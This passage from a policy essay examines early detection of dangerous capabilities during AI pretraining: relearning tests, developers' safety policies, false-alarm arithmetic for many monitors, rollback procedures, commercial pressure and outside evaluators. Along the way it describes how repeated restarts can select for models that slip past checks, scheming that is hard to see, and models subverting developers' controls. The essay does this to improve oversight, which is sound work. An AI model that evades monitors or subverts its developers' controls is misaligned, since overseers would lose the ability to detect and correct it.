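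A developer who stopped at 1 million tokens could not tell whether the intervention had prevented the capability or only delayed it, because a gap of 2 percentage points on 1,000 questions could easily be chance. Even after prevention, enough fine-tuning can still teach the model the subject. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the suppressed models learned more slowly than the filtered ones. If a treated model likewise learns more slowly than one never exposed to the subject, the developer should check whether it has become slower at learning everything.

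An intervention can also merely delay a capability within pretraining, for example if the treated run acquires it at 1.5 trillion tokens instead of 1.19 trillion.

### An internal measurement kept in reserve

Training against a detector can make it unreliable, so the developer should reserve at least one internal measurement that was not used to trigger or guide the intervention. That measurement must also detect the capability when it emerges in the comparison branch. Otherwise, a negative result in the treated run is not evidence that the intervention worked.

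The defense by Li and colleagues pushes chosen neurons into a range where they respond weakly to further training. After training with the defense, this response was about 24 percent lower on the defender's forbidden text and 11 percent lower on harmless text. These internal measurements confirm that the defense had the effect it was trained to have, but they aren't independent evidence that the model resists learning.

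Luo and colleagues used a better design. They trained a probe to recognize grammatical categories from sentences that used only the permitted rules, then tested it on sentences that used the deleted rules. The probe remained accurate long after the model had stopped generating sentences with those rules. Similarly, in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a probe could still read the secret perfectly after the edit had removed it from the model's output.

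A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A large internal change also doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that versions with a larger internal change on the target subject tended to recover more of the lost knowledge after fine-tuning (rank correlation 0.65).

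### General ability and nearby knowledge

A damaged model can pass all the previous checks. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, some versions of the model recovered little knowledge only because their general behavior had collapsed. Shilov and colleagues guarded against this by also comparing models that were equally good at general knowledge.

Average loss can hide severe damage to a neighboring subject. Glarou and Jaggi tried one set of optimizer averages for both ordinary training and suppression, instead of separate sets. In a model with 113 million weights, general loss hardly changed, but the added loss on biology papers rose from 0.57 to 25.60. The added medical loss also rose, from 0.47 to 10.99, but nearly all of that increase disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps. A developer who checked only medical and general loss would have chosen the shared averages, which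 were the worse method.

The model should also still be able to learn harmless subjects. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three defended models on harmless data, and after two passes through the data these models' loss was within 0.005 of the undefended models'. None of these tests would show that a model had lost a useful skill nobody thought to measure.

### Monitoring to the end of training

The developer should repeat the behavioral and internal checks for the rest of pretraining, and again after midtraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Later data may contain the removed subject, and even unrelated data can restore the capability. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on questions in the same format as the removed ones, but about different people or things, restored forgotten answers, while text about the same people or things in a different format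 did not. A filter that looks only for the removed subject would therefore miss the same-format examples that are more likely to restore it.

Relearning tests take more compute, so a developer might run them only at the end of each stage. If the capability has returned, the developer can use the checkpoints saved between stages to find roughly when it returned and look at what changed at that point.

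### Which checks researchers have run

Studies of circuits and studies of knowledge have mostly used different checks. Wang and Murfet chose their data using susceptibilities and judged the result by prefix-matching scores, a separate internal measurement. Şahin and colleagues tested copying directly and found that it had survived their penalty. Neither team reported a relearning test.

Rathi and Radford, Shilov and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi all ran relearning tests and measured performance on nearby subjects, but none used an internal measurement to check whether the knowledge was gone. Rathi and Radford trained probes on their filtered models to study why the models could still learn to refuse medical questions. They found that the models could distinguish medical text from other text but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Shilov and colleagues relied on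 loss throughout because their models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge.

All five teams compared treated models with untreated ones, but none intervened in response to a warning during a live run. Nobody has yet shown that such an intervention can pass all the checks.

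## Whether developers could use early detection as a control point

A control point is a stage at which a developer has the information, means and authority to change or stop a training run. Early detection would supply the information. Developers already have some of the means, since they roll back unstable runs and adjust the data mixture between stages. Whether anyone has the authority to act on an alarm depends on company policy, the law and what the company would lose by delaying the run.

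### Commitments about training

Leading developers' safety policies mostly tie testing to how a model is used, not to its progress through a training run. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all released models and any internally used models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. If it finds such an internal model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy sets no schedule for testing checkpoints during a training run.

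An earlier version of Anthropic's policy did link testing to compute. From October 2024, comprehensive assessments were due after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, or after six months of improvements in post-training. The previous interval of three months had left teams too little time to improve their tests. In its list of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits finishing one round three days late.

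Even a rule that requires a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute would seldom trigger one during a run. If a pretraining run uses ten times the effective compute of the last model the developer assessed, it reaches the fourfold mark 40 percent of the way through and ends before the sixteenfold mark. That single test could detect steadily growing knowledge of pathogens, but it would probably not fall between the appearance of a precursor and the appearance of the capability it supports.

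Anthropic's commitment to pause has also become more conditional. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards.

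Under the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, but it cannot yet make an equally strong case itself. In other situations, it may still pause and says it would "strongly consider" doing so. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the 2026 rewrite broke promises many people had relied on.

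The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, has drafted a template with more explicit steps for halting a run. The template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for developers whose models are behind the leading ones. Before training its best model further, a developer following it writes a safety case, an argument from evidence that the next increase in scale will not produce a hazardous capability without adequate safeguards. A third party must approve the safety case, and the developer halts any training that would exceed the approved scale. The developer repeats its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every six months. It also halts training if it cannot confirm, within four weeks of starting the tests, that its security is adequate for the model's capabilities.

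In a run as short as the initial pretraining of Olmo 3, a test 40 percent of the way through would begin around day 18 of 44, so the four weeks would end after the run did. The safety case would give more protection, because the developer has to agree on a limit before training reaches it.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests using general benchmark scores as another trigger, and testing a model when its scores pass the previous best, including during training. These scores are easy to measure, but a model could acquire a dangerous specialized capability while its general scores were still unremarkable.

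Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires safeguards before release once a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, but requires them during development only at the "Critical" level. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold, meant to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. In the 2024 version, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute.

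The safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer than any other public rule to requiring tests during a training run. Developers that sign it agree to run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by training compute or stage of development, and to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. They choose the trigger points and the criteria, so they could include measurements of the model's internals but do not have to.

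California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not prescribe any tests during a training run.

### What developers do during a run

The loss curve already works as a control point. Biderman and colleagues report that AI labs use scaling laws, which predict the final loss from model size and compute, to plan runs and to flag those that depart from the forecast early on. Such a departure is a sign that training may be going wrong, but a model can learn something dangerous while its loss matches the forecast exactly.

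Some developers test intermediate versions of their models. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 describes early versions that were too willing to follow harmful instructions from the operator of an application. The company later found it had left out a fine-tuning dataset meant to prevent this, and the problem mostly went away after it restored the data and made other changes. A pretraining monitor would need to produce the same sequence of warning, diagnosis and corrected training. But this model was already an assistant that could show the problem in conversation, and the missing dataset belonged to post-training.

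Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on automated monitoring during training and on a review before the company uses a model internally. It also lists sudden changes in capabilities or tendencies with scale among the limitations of its argument that risk is low. The company plans to centralize logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, including training data or processes that conflict with its published principles. Such logs could show when someone had added unsuitable data, but not, by themselves, which capability a model was acquiring from ordinary data.

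Outside evaluators have usually seen models even later. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often worked on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Tests at that stage could not have caught several recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

### Fifty monitors on one run

A developer watching for many unwanted capabilities would have to deal with the combined false alarms of all its monitors. Suppose it has 50 independent monitors, and each one goes off at some point in 5 percent of clean runs, in which none of the capabilities emerges. The chance of at least one false alarm in a clean run is

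1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92

or 92 percent, and the average number is 2.5. To bring the chance of any false alarm down to 5 percent, each monitor could go off in only about 0.1 percent of clean runs. Demonstrating that rate for a single monitor would take about 3,000 blocked runs without a false alarm.

Real monitors would be correlated, because many would respond to the same event, such as a change in the learning rate or the data mixture. If all 50 always went off together, the chance of a false alarm would be 5 percent. The chance for real monitors would probably fall between that and the figure for independent monitors. Correlated monitors also provide less protection, because a problem that escapes one is more likely to escape the others.

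Now suppose one of the 50 capabilities is forming, and its monitor has a 90 percent chance of detecting it. The developer can expect 0.9 true alarms and 2.45 false ones, so about 27 percent of alarms would be real. If a second, independent test with the same error rates had to confirm each alarm, about 87 percent of confirmed alarms would be real, and only 12 percent of clean runs would produce a confirmed false alarm. However, the chance of detecting the capability would fall from 90 to 81 percent.

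The second test has to measure something different from the first, as the two parts of Howe's combined rule did. If a model's scores rise on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, for example, the developer's second test might be new questions written by specialists, or light fine-tuning of a copy of the model.

The cost of confirming an alarm depends mostly on whether training pauses during the investigation. The table uses the speed and price assumed earlier for Olmo 3 and covers a clean run with 50 independent monitors. Each investigation takes three days. If training continues, the developer tests a copy of the checkpoint on 64 separate GPUs. A developer that acts on an alarm goes back 0.05 trillion tokens from the point of the alarm, or about nine hours of training.

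| Response to an alarm | Average delay | Average cost | Unneeded changes to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back and change the run at once | 0.9 days | $45,000 | 2.5 |
| Pause the run, then act if confirmed | 7.5 days | $371,000 | 0.125 |
| Keep training, then act if confirmed | 0.4 days | $44,000 | 0.125 |

Testing a copy while training continues costs about as much as acting immediately and leads to one-twentieth as many unneeded changes. Pausing training instead costs more than eight times as much. On a hypothetical run with 100,000 GPUs at the same price, the pauses alone would cost an average of $36 million. By this arithmetic, continuing is the better choice, as in the earlier rollback example, provided the model can do no harm in the meantime. That is a reasonable assumption for a pretraining checkpoint that nobody is using, although someone could still steal it.

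### Interpreting an alarm before the lead time runs out

The error rates in this example are assumptions, and a developer would struggle to measure them for a frontier model, which it normally trains only once. The developer could not tell from that one run whether an unusually early signal was due to the training recipe or to chance. Because so few precursors are known, most of the 50 monitors would have to track behavioral scores or general signs of change.

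Developers also change the training recipe between runs, adopting new data, architectures and optimizer settings to improve the model, and each change can invalidate a threshold set on the previous recipe. Howe warns that a monitor tuned not to raise alarms on its original runs "goes blind exactly when the recipe changes". Before the main run, a developer could recalibrate its monitors on small models trained with the new recipe, though the thresholds might not apply to a much larger model.

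Once an alarm goes off, someone has to decide what it means, and evidence from finished models suggests that this can take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and concerned models that existed on July 15, almost four months earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low. But even with extensive access to private data, the reviewers could say only that it was plausible the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

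Anthropic has had trouble with the same kind of threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Both cases concern a broad ability to do research. A score for copying repeated text is far easier to interpret, but the capabilities that developers worry about are closer to research ability.

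A pretraining alarm would leave developers much less time. In the earlier example of a 44-day run, an alarm on day 20 indicated emergence around day 24, but possibly by day 22. A team might therefore have only two days to confirm the alarm, choose a response and get approval. The team could do this only if it had prepared the second test, the filtered data and the restart procedure before the run.

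### Changing the run automatically

Software already restarts training runs automatically after loss spikes, and a developer could extend this to unwanted capabilities. If a capability score left its permitted range, the software would return to an earlier checkpoint, switch to filtered data and resume training. The main argument for this design is that the developer commits to a response before knowing how much a delay would cost. Nobody could raise the threshold after weeks of training or keep requesting tests until the capability had formed. The software could also respond when the warning came less than an hour before the capability formed.

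Capability alarms are much less clear-cut than loss spikes. With 50 monitors, software that acted on every alarm would make an average of 2.5 unneeded changes to a clean run. Each would take little compute but could do lasting harm, as suppressing grammatical attention did to BERT.

Repeated automatic changes can also lead a developer to fool itself. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes this problem in post-training, where a developer notices bad behavior, adjusts training and carries on. Each adjustment may be reasonable, but over many rounds the process selects for models that no longer trigger the developer's checks.

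The effect can be large even when the changes do nothing. Suppose a capability survives every attempt to remove it, and a monitor misses it 10 percent of the time, independently on each attempt. After seven restarts, the chance that at least one branch has passed the monitor is

1 − 0.9^7 = 0.52

A system that kept restarting until the detector raised no alarm would therefore have a more than 50% chance of accepting a bad branch within seven attempts. Developers could reduce this risk by limiting the number of restarts before a review, or by checking branches with a measurement that the software never uses to choose between them.

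Fixed rules also depend on tests specified in advance, which Anthropic said can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger requires. In October 2024, the company stopped relying on such tests and began to require an overall argument that its models were far enough from dangerous thresholds. An automatic system cannot make such an argument, so it is best suited to a narrow target with a well-tested metric and a response that is easy to reverse.

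Some actions need less certainty because they don't change the model. After any alarm, software could block deletion of the most recent checkpoints, measure the score more often, start the second test on a copy of the model and restrict access to the weights. These steps would preserve the developer's options while people investigated.

### Human review before any change

Reviewers can use information that a threshold leaves out. They might know that the data mixture changed the day before, or notice that three alarms respond to the same batch of documents. They could also use a crosscoder to check whether the features that formed around the time of the alarm are related to the target. In the example with 50 monitors, this kind of confirmation reduces the unneeded changes from 2.5 to 0.125.

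But review takes time and depends on people with reasons to continue training. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Both bodies must approve a Risk Report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. This procedure suits a report published a few times a year but would be slow for an alarm that allows two days to respond.

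A developer could delegate the first decision to a small group on call, with authority to roll back a limited share of the run, perhaps 2 percent, which is no more than some teams already accept to keep training stable. Executives would decide whether to roll back further or abandon the run. The group would need a deadline and a default, because otherwise the run would continue during any delay. For example, if the group had not shown the alarm to be false within two days, the run would return to the last checkpoint in the permitted range.

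The default has to depend on the quality of the evidence. Rolling back by default would be sensible for a capability whose alarm had predicted emergence in several smaller models trained with the same recipe. For a new general signal, it would bring back many of the problems of the automatic system, because reviewers often could not rule out an alarm in two days.

Review would also be more credible if the people judging the alarm did not report to those responsible for finishing the model. In METR's template, a third party must approve the safety case before a developer scales up further. An outside body might be able to approve a limit before a run, but it would need staff already inside the company to judge an alarm within a few days.

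### Using alarms to schedule tests and safeguards

More modestly, a developer could leave the run unchanged and use early detection to decide when to test the model more closely. After an alarm on day 20, the developer might schedule thorough capability tests for day 24 and the end of pretraining. Meanwhile, the developer could prepare stronger security, plan refusal training and postpone any internal use of the model.

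Anthropic has used a trigger like this before. In 2024, the company changed its threshold for a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt into a "checkpoint", which here is a level of ability, not a saved copy of the model. Reaching the checkpoint prompted further evaluation and faster work on stronger safeguards, but no longer automatically required those safeguards. The company had decided that the abilities it first specified did not justify the stricter standard by themselves.

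This approach can work with much less reliable alarms, because a false one leads to a few days of testing on a copy, which costs about $9,000 at the prices used above. The developer could therefore also use general signals such as the spectral heat capacity. Even a late alarm has some value, because a pretraining checkpoint still goes through midtraining and post-training before release.

The forecast might come too late for the slower safeguards. Protecting weights against a capable attacker could require new hardware, stricter access rules and outside audits, which would take much longer than four days. Developers should therefore put general security in place before the run and reserve the alarm for decisions they can carry out quickly. The most useful of these may be when to test. Developers could use the alarm to schedule a test just after the expected date of a sudden change, which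 a fixed schedule can easily miss by weeks.

The main objection to only scheduling a later test is that the developer lets the capability form. The developer then has to rely on refusal training and unlearning, which are often easy to undo, or accept an expensive restart. Filtering also becomes less effective the later it starts, so waiting for more certainty weakens that option. A later test would be too weak a response to a capability that would be dangerous in a stolen checkpoint.

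On current evidence, scheduling tests is the easiest of the three uses to justify, because alarms only have to time tests better than a fixed schedule would. Human review with the power to change the run requires a monitor with known error rates. Automatic changes require both that and an intervention known to work partway through a run, which nobody has yet demonstrated for a dangerous capability. A developer could begin by using alarms to schedule tests and recording how often each monitor's alarms proved correct. Over several runs, these records would provide some of the evidence needed to let the best monitors trigger human review or automatic changes.

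### The pressure to keep training

Developers that stop may lose ground to others that don't, which is the reason Anthropic gives for making its commitments conditional. It argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

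These arguments concern long pauses across a company or an industry and apply much less to a single rollback. Going back nine hours in a 44-day run would not determine which developer gets ahead. Competition would matter more if the alarm returned after every restart, or if the response removed something customers wanted. A developer could probably filter text about enhancing pathogens without losing many sales, but text about software vulnerabilities overlaps with knowledge that makes a model useful to programmers.

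The pressure to continue also depends on timing. Ten percent of the way through a run, the developer has spent a tenth of its computing budget and has made fewer promises about the finished model. Near the end, it has spent almost all of the money and may have announced a launch date. This is a good reason to look for problems early, but the earliest evidence is usually the most ambiguous, so a manager who wants to continue can honestly point to the uncertainty.

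Developers also have more reason to fix some problems than others. Apollo Research notes that developers already study training to find faults that hurt a model's abilities or usefulness. If a model's scheming were hard to see in the finished product, the product team would have no commercial reason to look for it. Apollo Research has the impression that alignment work during development is already rushed and short of resources. A pretraining monitor would compete for the same staff and computing time, and even if it worked, customers would never see the problem it had prevented.

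Companies sometimes accept a commercial cost. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (November 30, 2026), Eadicicco reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause on release can limit misuse by customers, but it does not keep a model from acquiring a capability, and the company still has to protect the weights and control internal use.

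Amodei prefers legislation that would apply to the whole industry. It would combine risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. If every competitor had to respond to a confirmed alarm, a developer would lose less by doing so. But a legal duty to respond would need an agreed definition of an alarm. If the law punished developers for ignoring alarms without requiring particular monitors, it could encourage them to install fewer monitors.

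### What outsiders could verify

A developer's statement that it watched a run and found nothing is difficult to check, because the evidence consists of private checkpoints and training data. Apollo Research proposes three kinds of outside assessment. They are designed to look for scheming during post-training, but similar ones could cover pretraining:

- **Checkpoint evaluations.** The developer runs a fixed set of tests supplied by the evaluator, or gives the evaluator direct access to intermediate models. Direct access is more useful because the evaluator can follow up on surprising results.
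- **Data inspections.** The evaluator examines what the model learned from, perhaps only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently.
- **Process reviews.** The developer shares a record of what it noticed at each point and how it changed training in response.

Fixed tests would suit a pretraining alarm, since the developer ought to choose the metric and threshold before the run anyway. The developer could give the evaluator a record of these choices on the first day. The evaluator could later compare the scores with the promised response and ask about any breach of the threshold that led to no action. Most internal measurements would require access to the weights, but the developer could run the evaluator's code on its own computers and return only the scores.

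Apollo Research expects the burden to be manageable because the assessment can proceed alongside training. Testing earlier checkpoints need not delay the release, as testing the final one does. Protecting trade secrets is harder. Training data is mainly valuable in bulk, so a developer can protect it by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much anyone takes out. But an evaluator can remember a short algorithmic secret, so developers usually rely on confidentiality agreements to protect those.

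Even with these checks, a developer could mislead an evaluator by omitting an alarm from the log or by testing checkpoints from a branch it later abandoned. The evaluator would need evidence that the tested checkpoints led to the released model. One possibility is to replay a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and see whether it produces the next, but Abdullah X has so far shown exact replay only on a single GPU.

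Independent evaluators' access has improved quickly. In October 2026, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, completed their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. They explain that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The same month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive.

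Giving outside evaluators more access has not made the evidence public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust both that METR saw enough and that it judged the evidence well. An assessment of pretraining would probably face similar redactions.

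OpenAI is trying a similar arrangement. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining models during training, evaluation and internal use. They will study, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls. OpenAI has agreed to let the team publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, which should include any limits on what it was allowed to see.

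In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. An evaluator who can only publish a report may be able to show months later that a developer ignored a warning. METR's template would give outsiders more influence, because a developer would need a third party's approval to continue training beyond the agreed scale.
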